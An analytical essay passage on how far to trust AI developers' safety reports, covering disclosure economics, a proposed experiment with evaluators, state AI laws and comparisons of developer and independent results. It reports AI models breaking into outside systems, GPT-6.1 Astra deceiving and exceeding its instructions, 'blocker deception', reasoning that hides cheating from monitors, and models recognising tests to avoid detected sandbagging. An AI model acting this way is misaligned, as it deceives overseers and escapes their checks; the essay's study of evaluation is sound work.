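Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out, the second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", which is correct in his model if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information.

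Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to reading a system card. The seller shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. If a developer has run 50 comparable tests and has room to report ten, the reader should assume that the other 40 went no better than the weakest of the ten. This is sceptical, but much less so than assuming that all 40 went very badly.

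The case for scepticism can be just as strong when testing is secret. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who gathers evidence unobserved and can misreport it only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender found.

Real sellers often stay silent for other reasons. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic unravelling argument, many of them strong. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products, but a developer that never ran a test doesn't know the result. Another is that disclosure costs nothing, but the details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. The paper also describes sellers who hold back a good score for fear of having to publish a worse one later.

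How much these exceptions matter depends on how common they are. Suppose that half of 100 developers have unsafe models. Sixty developers run a test. The 30 with safe models get good results and publish them, while the 30 with unsafe models get bad results and say nothing. The other 40, half of them with unsafe models, never run the test. Of the 70 silent developers, 50 have unsafe models, so a reader should put the chance that a silent developer's model is unsafe at about 71 percent. A reader would be too suspicious to assume 100 percent and too trusting to stay at the 50 percent rate for all developers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that laboratory subjects were more often too trusting than too suspicious.

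### An experiment with known answers

Researchers could test for naïve cynicism by giving evaluators reports on models whose true scores the researchers already know. They could test open-weight models far more heavily than a developer normally would and treat the results as the true scores. They would then write short reports in the style of a system card. Some would be honest, and others would contain a known amount of inflation, produced by picking the best of many runs or by weak elicitation. Every report would list all the tests, so that suspicion about missing results didn't affect the evaluators' answers.

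Three features of the reports would vary independently. The label would attribute the report to either the model's developer or an independent laboratory. The introduction would either describe the evaluator and developer as partners in making the model safe or leave this out. The method would be either weak, such as a single run with little elicitation, or strong, with repeated runs and complete logs. This would give eight versions of each report, all with the same score.

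Evaluators would record the score they expected before reading each report. Afterwards they would estimate the true score and how much the reported score was inflated. They could estimate the inflation by marking a range on a scale, as Turner and colleagues propose for assessors of medical studies. The middle of the range gives the assumed bias and its width gives the bias uncertainty.

These answers let researchers distinguish between kinds of excess discount. Suppose an evaluator expected a score of 90, read a reported score of 96 and concluded that the true score was 90.67. If the evaluator assumed 5 points of inflation, the corrected score was 91, and the evaluator moved two-thirds of the way towards it. The mistake was assuming too much inflation. If the evaluator assumed only 2 points, the corrected score was 94, and the evaluator moved just one-sixth of the way towards it. This evaluator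 has a realistic view of developers but gives their evidence too little weight, so reassurance about developers' motives would not help.

Varying the method shows whether evaluators respond to the evidence or only to who produced it. Suppose the strong method cuts the average bias to half a point, the bias uncertainty to an SD of 0.5 and the noise to an SD of 1. The well-informed reader's discount on a score of 96 then falls from 3.3 points to 0.9. A reader who considers only the developer's motive still assumes 5 points of bias, and their discount falls only from 5.3 points to 5.1. The excess discount roughly doubles because this reader doesn't adjust the assumed bias when the evidence improves. However, an evaluator might reasonably suspect that a developer described a careful method without following it, so the researchers would need to confirm to participants that each method was carried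 out as described.

If researchers assign source labels at random, reports labelled as the developer's are no more inflated than the others, and an ideal reader who knew this would ignore the labels. Evaluators might still discount the developer's reports more because of their experience with real developers, and in their daily work they might be right to. Random labels therefore show how much the source alone changes an evaluator's judgement, but not whether the change is excessive. To find that out, researchers have to compare the inflation that evaluators expect with the inflation in real reports, which only independent tests of the same models can measure.

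Medical research offers a precedent for this comparison. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* (2020) compared experts' opinions about the bias in randomised trials with estimates from data on large collections of trials. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) combine the two, with experts starting from the measured bias of similar trials and adjusting it for the details of the trial they are assessing. Evaluators of AI could do the same once there are enough independent tests of developers' results.

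### Leniency and accuracy

Shared-goal framing might make evaluators more lenient without making them more accurate. Suppose that every model in the study has a true score of 92, that honest reports give 92, and that inflated ones give 98. Suppose also, for simplicity, that evaluators take the same number of points off every report, 4 without the framing and 1 with it. The errors below are squared so that large ones count for more.

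| | Estimate from an honest report | Squared error | Estimate from an inflated report | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the framing | 88 | 16 | 94 | 4 |
| With the framing | 91 | 1 | 97 | 25 |

The framing would look very helpful if the researchers had used only honest reports, and very harmful if they had used only inflated ones. In each condition, evaluators take the same amount off both kinds of report, so the framing doesn't make them any better at telling the two apart. The researchers should therefore score honest and inflated reports separately and check how much more evaluators take off the inflated ones, which would ideally be 6 points here. If the framing led evaluators to read more carefully, this difference would grow, and their judgement would have improved whatever happened to the average discount.

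When the framing only makes people more lenient, its value depends on how common inflated reports are. With the figures in the table, it lowers the average squared error if fewer than about 42 percent of reports are inflated. If overestimating a model's safety is 20 times as bad as underestimating it, that limit falls to about 3 percent. The same leniency could therefore help in an industry where most reports are honest but be dangerous if a few are badly inflated.

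Paying participants less for larger squared errors would give them a reason to state their real average estimate. Adding a safety margin out of professional habit would cost them money, so they would have less reason to do it.

### How many evaluators it would take

Suppose evaluators' estimates from the same report have a standard deviation (SD) of 4 points. The 2 points of excess discount in the example are then an effect of 0.5 SD. Researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5 percent significance level, and about 175 per group for an effect of 0.3 SD. Testing whether a better method shrinks the effect of the source label takes more people, because it compares two label effects that are each estimated with error. Detecting a change of 0.5 SD in the label's effect would take about 500 participants in total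 if each made one judgement.

The evaluators with privileged access may not have 350 or 500 suitable staff in total. Researchers could recruit other machine-learning specialists or students, but they lack the evaluators' experience with developers, which may have made the evaluators more cynical or more accurate.

A practical design has each evaluator judge many reports, some labelled as the developer's and some as independent. Some people are stricter than others about everything, and comparing each person's judgements of the two kinds of report removes this difference. Averaging over several reports also reduces the effect of careless or unlucky answers. Suppose half the variance in single judgements comes from stable differences between people, and the effect of the label varies from person to person with an SD of 0.5. If each evaluator read eight reports under each label, about 35 evaluators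 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, compared with the 350 needed for the design with separate groups.

Evaluators who see both labels may guess the purpose of the study and try to appear fair. Varying other features of the reports would make the purpose less obvious. Each report should also carry the developer's label for some evaluators and the independent laboratory's for others, so that an unusually convincing report doesn't favour either source. The shared-goal framing is harder to vary for the same evaluator, because someone who has just read about a partnership will still remember it when reading later reports. Researchers would have to give the framing to only half of the evaluators, which again requires large groups, or hold two sessions some weeks apart.

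## Does a finding about couples and debaters carry over to institutions?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that evaluators discount too much rests mainly on an analogy with spouses, debaters and darts players. How well the analogy holds depends on whether the differences between a household and an AI company change how biased the reports are, how biased readers expect them to be, or both.

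### The case for the analogy

The staff of an evaluation organisation are people who, like the participants in the 1999 studies, have to guess how far someone else's account leans in that person's favour. The participants were especially suspicious of people with a vested interest, and developers have an obvious one.

An evaluator can also see a company's motives more easily than its methods. Only someone with the company's records can find out how many times it ran a test, and an evaluator without them may judge the result by the company's motive instead.

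*Naïve Cynicism* (Benforado and Hanson, 2008) extends the idea from personal relationships to policy debates. It argues that people explain conduct by character and choice and overlook circumstances. For example, corporate leaders who exaggerate earnings may be responding to market pressures and widely shared beliefs, while the public sees only greed. The paper's main case is the debate over "bad apple" prison guards. A case like this can show that the idea fits a public argument, but it doesn't measure how much anyone in the argument overestimated an opponent's bias.

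Some people attribute AI companies' statements to self-interest. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the company's statements about the attack "self-serving". But an attorney general's job in a lawsuit is to accuse, so the word is weak evidence of how evaluators think. It is also a fair description if the allegations are true.

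### Evidence that only one side holds

Anna was in the kitchen with Ben, so she can draw on what she saw when she guesses how much credit he will claim for the dinner. An evaluator often has no comparable first-hand knowledge of a developer's work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, note that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents only because the companies disclosed them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet.

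A reader who knows that such records exist but can't see them should give a developer's report less weight. A large discount is therefore weaker evidence of cynicism here than it would be between spouses.

The Anthropic case also involves an error unrelated to motive. The company didn't notice the break-ins when they happened, so it couldn't have reported them then. An evaluator who considers only what a developer would want to hide won't account for what the developer doesn't know, and may discount its results too little.

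### No agreed true value

Unlike a couple's shares of responsibility, safety results don't add up to a fixed total, and developers and evaluators sometimes disagree about what a correct result would be.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a dispute of this kind. OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework therefore called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that the company appeared to have released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it judged the model could not do. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy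 and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

Nobody can measure how many points OpenAI's conclusion favoured OpenAI by, because the parties disagree about what the framework required and have no agreed way to measure autonomy. A critic can therefore remain confident that OpenAI made an excuse, while an employee remains confident that it offered an honest clarification.

The 1999 comparison of expected with actual answers still works without an agreed true value. An evaluator who has tested a model could write down the score they expect the developer to publish. Suppose the evaluator measures 90 on the invented safety index and predicts that the developer will publish 96, but the developer publishes 92. The evaluator expected a result 4 points more favourable than the published one, whatever the true score is. A consistent error in that direction over many reports would be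 the closest institutional equivalent of naïve cynicism. It would not show how much bias came from results the developer never published.

### Reports written for readers who expect spin

A safety report can affect a company's sales, lawsuits and reputation, unlike a spouse's private answer to a researcher. The staff and lawyers who write the report also know that readers will doubt it, and this can change what they write. That couldn't happen in the 1999 studies because the partners answered separately.

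Suppose the most natural way to score a model gives 92, and a more flattering but defensible way gives 95. The developer expects readers to take off 3 points, so it publishes 95. Readers take off 3 and get 92. Their discount is right, but only because the developer expected it and they expected a flattering score. If a second developer with an identical model publishes 92, the same readers will infer 89, and that developer has a reason to choose the flattering method next time.

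Evaluators' suspicion can therefore create some of the bias they expect. A researcher who compared the bias evaluators assume with the actual bias in this industry would find no excess discount, even though everyone might do better if developers reported plainly and readers believed them. A single evaluator can't bring that about, because an evaluator who stopped discounting would overestimate the models whose developers still published 95.

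Lawyers can make a report more flattering or less. They may cut a damaging admission, but they may also insist on qualifying a confident claim that could later prove false. Which effect is larger probably varies between companies and between parts of the same report.

### Biased reports from candid employees

A person's self-serving account comes from that person's judgement, but an organisation can produce a biased account even if everyone in it judges fairly, because someone has to decide what to test.

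Suppose a company's model would score 95, 94, 93, 80 and 78 in five areas of safety, an average of 88. Managers pay for tests in only the first three areas, where the company already has good methods and experienced staff. The published average is 94, which overstates the model's safety by 6 points. This happens even though the testers worked carefully and reported what they found, and the managers may have thought only about the budget.

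An evaluator could rightly believe every tester and still need to take 6 points off the reported result. An evaluator who wrongly accused the testers of spin would still be roughly right about the report. Evidence about how candid individuals are, including the 1999 finding that spouses were even-handed, is therefore a poor guide to how far a company's reports err.

The company can also affect what outsiders find. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

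But an organisation can also be less biased than its members. It can commit to a list of tests before anyone sees a result, or assign one team to look for faults in another team's work. Couples rarely take such precautions. Whether a given company is more or less self-serving than a typical spouse depends on its procedures, so it can't be inferred from studies of couples.

### What evaluators have that spouses lack

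Unlike the 1999 participants, professional evaluators also have training, written standards, colleagues who review their work, and repeated dealings with the same few companies. Nobody appears to have measured how these differences affect excess discount in AI evaluation, so what follows is prediction.

Training evaluators to judge methods should lower the excess discount, because they can then respond to the quality of a test instead of guessing from the developer's interests. Training built around famous scandals should raise it, because trainees would study companies that cheated, seldom hear of those that reported accurately, and so overestimate the usual bias.

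Written standards should reduce excessive discounting when they tie the discount to features of the evidence, such as whether the developer kept complete logs. A rule that treats all developer evidence as weak would increase excessive discounting of the best reports. Standards can also give the developer a chance to reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. These corrections would remove some unfounded suspicions.

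Group review mostly cancels reviewers' individual errors. Suppose nine reviewers overestimate a developer's bias by 3 points on average, and their individual errors vary independently around that average with an SD of 3. The group's average then has an SD of only 1 point, but it is still centred 3 points too high. Review should therefore leave the shared overestimate about the same and make the group more confident in it. The overestimate could grow if reviewers fear looking lenient towards a company more than looking harsh. Including a reviewer who has worked inside a developer might reduce it, if that person isn't too trusting.

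Repeated dealings should reduce excess discount if evaluators find out how accurate earlier reports were. An evaluator might assume that a developer's scores are biased by 5 points on average, with an uncertainty (SD) of 2 points, when the true average is 2. Each independent check of a published score gives an estimate of that average with an SD of 3 points. If these estimates average 2 points, the assumed bias should fall to about 3.1 points after four checks and 2.6 after nine. Without such checks, evaluators learn very little from a long acquaintance. This may be why the couples were still cynical after years of marriage, since spouses seldom see each other's private answers.

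Familiarity can also lead evaluators to discount developers' results too little. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to avoid offending it. People also move between evaluators and developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another contributor who now works at the state office that receives developers' incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge of how developers work, but also give evaluators a personal stake in good relations. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction.

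### How state laws change the incentives

Large AI developers now have legal duties about what they report, unlike spouses, who can exaggerate their share of the housework without breaking the law. Three American states have written very similar rules for developers.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.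 The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same prohibitions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
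| Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

These rules should discourage outright falsehood about the gravest risks, but they don't address much of the bias in safety reports. They define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A flattering figure for how often a model cheats on coding tasks may fall outside that definition.

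The good-faith exception matters more for naïve cynicism. People with a self-serving bias usually believe what they say, so they can meet the exception's good-faith requirement. The law can still apply to them if their belief was unreasonable, but a developer's staff can lean towards a reassuring reading of ambiguous evidence without being unreasonable. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exception among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

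A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2 percent of it to a $1 million fine. If one misleading statement in ten were discovered, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per statement, probably far less than a large developer could gain by releasing a model a month earlier. Public exposure, or a lawsuit under other laws, is likely to be a stronger deterrent. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes.

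Exposure depends on somebody finding out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Akerman also sees no clear mechanism yet for verifying compliance in California or New York. Watchdogs have done some of the checking so far. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Outsiders can spot a missing document much more easily than a weak test described in a complete one.

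The ban on misleading statements may also encourage silence. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that companies can lower their legal risk by not talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't omit the required summaries, but they can keep them short and give fewer interviews. They would then resemble Grossman's apple seller, who may be vague but can't lie. Evaluators should trust such a company's definite statements more than before and be more suspicious of its vague ones.

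Illinois goes furthest towards letting outsiders check developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

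The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, including the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, or published a summary inconsistent with its own records. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat any test. If the company in the earlier example had written a framework covering only its three best areas, it could pass the audit and still overstate its model's safety by 6 points.

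The laws should therefore reduce false statements and broken promises more than they reduce weak elicitation or a favourable choice of tests. If the laws do lower the average bias, evaluators who don't update their estimates of it will become more cynical relative to the facts. An evaluator who assumes 5 points of bias when the average is 3 overestimates it by 2 points. If the average falls to 2 and the evaluator still assumes 5, the overestimate grows to 3 points.

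### What survives of the 1999 finding

Kruger and Gilovich found that people expected self-serving answers from their partners, and that the partners' answers were fairly even-handed. Only the first finding is a reasonable hypothesis about institutions. Evaluators are likely to infer bias from a developer's obvious interest, and they may infer too much, especially when they can't see the developer's methods and never learn how accurate its earlier reports were. If they do, they should over-discount careful, well-documented results the most, because suspicion based on motive doesn't shrink as the evidence improves.

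The fact that spouses and darts players were even-handed is no reason to expect companies to be. Companies have more at stake, and they can publish a biased report even if none of their employees is biased. An evaluator could reason exactly as those participants did and still be right about a developer, if the developer's reports are as biased as the evaluator expects.

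## How far do developers' own safety results differ from independent ones?

The best way to measure bias in developers' reports would be to collect many cases in which a developer and an outsider ran the same test on the same version of a model. The two sides have published few such cases. More often they ran different tests, or one gave a number and the other only a verdict.

### What the gap between two results measures

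An outsider's result contains errors too, so the gap between the two results isn't simply the developer's bias. On the invented safety index,

gap = (developer's bias − evaluator's bias) + (developer's noise − evaluator's noise)

Suppose the model's true score is 88 and there is no noise. If the developer reports 94 and the evaluator reports 93, the gap is only 1 point, although the developer's bias is 6 points, because the evaluator's score is also 5 points too high. If the evaluator's test is instead too harsh and gives 85, the gap is 9 points, which overstates the developer's bias by 50%.

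Different ways of counting cheating can also produce a large gap, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in its playbook for outside evaluations that METR's first count of successes gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. If OpenAI had published the first figure and METR the second, the difference would have looked like spin.

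### Flattering scores can be high or low

A high score on a capability benchmark can help a developer sell its model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, measured about 10 percent for the version OpenAI had just released. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also showed a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's. OpenAI's headline figure wasn't false, but it came from the most favourable setting.

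A developer can use the same freedom to get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the surrounding software condensed earlier parts of a long session, so that the model kept track of what mattered. Testing without this feature would have made the model look safer than it was. An evaluator can therefore ask whether a developer gave its model as much help in tests of dangerous abilities as in the tests it used for advertising.

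Outside evaluators can also fail to draw out a model's full ability, especially when they have little time or experience with it. OpenAI asks them to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, rather than only through a stripped-down interface. This should raise their danger scores, so a developer interested only in low scores would not ask for it.

When a developer changes its test method between releases, the change doesn't always favor the newer model. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems, removed the tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning, which should if anything have lowered the score. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, up from 5 for Opus 4.5. Reasoning probably raises the score, while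 extra trials only make it less noisy.

OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solves 80 percent of those 477 would score between 76.3 and 80.9 percent on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. A reader who compares two companies' headline scores may therefore attribute a gap of a few points to the models when it comes from a difference in method.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

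In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their results with those of four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public interface, usually with reasoning turned on. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

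OpenAI's results were mixed. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on one test of keeping a password secret. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming in tests.

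A company that only wanted to embarrass a rival would be unlikely to publish such mixed results. But each company had a reason to be polite, because it knew the other was about to publish results on its models.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models that Anthropic tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI wrote that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. It had also reported in earlier system cards that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak.

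The results for o4-mini look less consistent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* lists it among the reasoning models that resist jailbreaks, yet it was also one of the models that Anthropic found too willing to help with misuse. Both results can be right, since a model may resist trick prompts and still agree to direct harmful requests. A developer who published only the first result would have been accurate but would have made the model look safer than the two results together suggest.

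The exercise also exposed a bias in one of OpenAI's tests. The company put 60 forbidden questions to the models in roughly 20 disguised versions each, and an automated grader scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of that difference. In one case, OpenAI asked how a landlord could hide a wish to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Opus 4, which had instead listed lawful ways to screen tenants.

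Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for Anthropic's. Another test probably erred in Claude's favor, because its prompts came from people who had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. OpenAI replayed the same prompts to the Claude models, which did slightly better than o3. OpenAI disclosed both problems. Both could have arisen without anyone wanting a particular result, because a company naturally builds its tests around the models it knows. Independent evaluators can introduce similar errors if they develop a test on one company's models and use it on another's.

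### Where developers and outsiders agreed

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute considered this support for OpenAI's rating, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

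It is hard to tell whether this result helps or hurts OpenAI. The rating requires the company to provide stronger safeguards, but customers also learn from it that the model is unusually good at finding security flaws. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it would be if the result could only hurt the company.

The developer and an outside evaluator also reached similar conclusions about sabotage. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed, the company judged the risk from its models to be very low. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no instance of it. But two of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often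 refused to take part, which left the evaluators no work to inspect for sabotage in those cases.

| Model and subject | Developer's result | Outside result | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Model version, computing power, set of problems |
| o3, misuse and misalignment | Robust | Most robust of OpenAI's models tested | Each company used its own tests |
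| o4-mini, misuse | Resists most jailbreaks | More willing than o3 to help with misuse | Trick prompts in one, willingness to help in the other |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Meets the "Critical" threshold | Broke into the hardest simulated network | Different tests; safeguards off in the institute's |
| Anthropic's 2025 models, sabotage | Very low risk | No confirmed sabotage | A judgement of risk against observed behaviour; some different models |

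FrontierMath is the only case with scores from both the developer and an independent evaluator, and the developer wanted a high score on that test. None of the other cases has figures from both for the same measure of danger.

### What reports leave out

Newer system cards may supply more pairs of developer and independent results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment results from the UK institute and Apollo Research alongside the company's own, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for harmful manipulation. But the developer decides what goes into its card, and may be more willing to include outside results that agree with its own.

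Readers also need to know how each side got its result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed nine kinds of information, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

Developers wrote 13 of those reports and outside evaluators wrote seven. The developers' reports averaged about 0.8 and the outside reports 1.0, so the outside evaluators disclosed only slightly more. All seven outside reports scored zero on selection and payment. On this evidence, missing information isn't a sign that a developer has something to hide.

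Developers sometimes rely on each other's figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* uses competitors' own reported scores for their models where these were available. Google has an obvious motive to doubt those numbers, so its willingness to reprint them suggests it doesn't consider them wildly inflated, though it may just have been saving time. Either way, a score that appears in two companies' documents may have been measured only once.

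### Disclosures against interest

Developers also publish results that make them or their models look worse. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer report. During training, language about cheating fell by 61 percent, while features associated with cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

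In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, language about cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Someone monitoring only the text would have thought cheating was decreasing when it was increasing.

Google's disclosure is useful to other developers and did the company little harm, because it concerned a small run that wasn't part of any model Google sells. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports findings that are more awkward for OpenAI. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. Monitoring models' reasoning will therefore become harder as they improve, and OpenAI has relied on this monitoring to argue that its models are safe. But its competitors face the same problem, so admitting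 it doesn't put OpenAI at much of a disadvantage.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had planned an October release and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. This is good evidence that a bad result in a company's own tests can change what the company does.

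The decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence that OpenAI volunteers such results. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it earlier that day. OpenAI might have announced it anyway, but outsiders can't know. The company was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so the decision didn't leave it without a leading product.

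Unfavourable results about a model going on sale are more telling. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle that stopped its work, such as a missing file. When it released the new models, OpenAI acknowledged that they did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Customers could read about the fault while deciding whether to use the product.

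We can infer little about a developer's motives from some corrections. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the figures for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It had published the right figures a month earlier in another document. A mistake like this is evidence of bias only if the company's mistakes favour it more often than not, or if it is faster to correct those that make it look worse.

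An admission should raise a reader's trust more if it seriously hurts the developer. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or selective. A candid developer publishes 80 percent of its unfavourable results, while a selective one publishes 20 percent of those that would seriously hurt it and 70 percent of the rest. After one seriously damaging admission, the reader should think there is an 80 percent chance that the developer is candid. After a less damaging one, the chance is only 53 percent. The fault in GPT-6.2 is closer to the seriously damaging kind, and Google's small training run is closer to the less damaging kind.

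These are also only the disclosures that outsiders know about. A company that admits to five bad results may have had only those five, or it may have picked the mildest five of fifty. Readers could tell which if the company had published a list of its planned tests before running them.

### When the model recognises the test

Developers and evaluators can agree and both be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research examined whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, when it had reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still scored 100 percent on two versions of one test and 99.6 percent on another. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52 percent of the samples with this incentive, and in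 none of those without it.

The good scores could mean that the model doesn't sandbag, or that it avoids sandbagging when it suspects a test. In the worst case, a model that misbehaves in ordinary use never does so when it recognises a test. The rate that testers see is then

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 52 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 4.8 percent. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, they will measure 1 percent. A developer and an independent evaluator whose tests are equally recognisable will get the same underestimate, and their agreement will make it look well supported.

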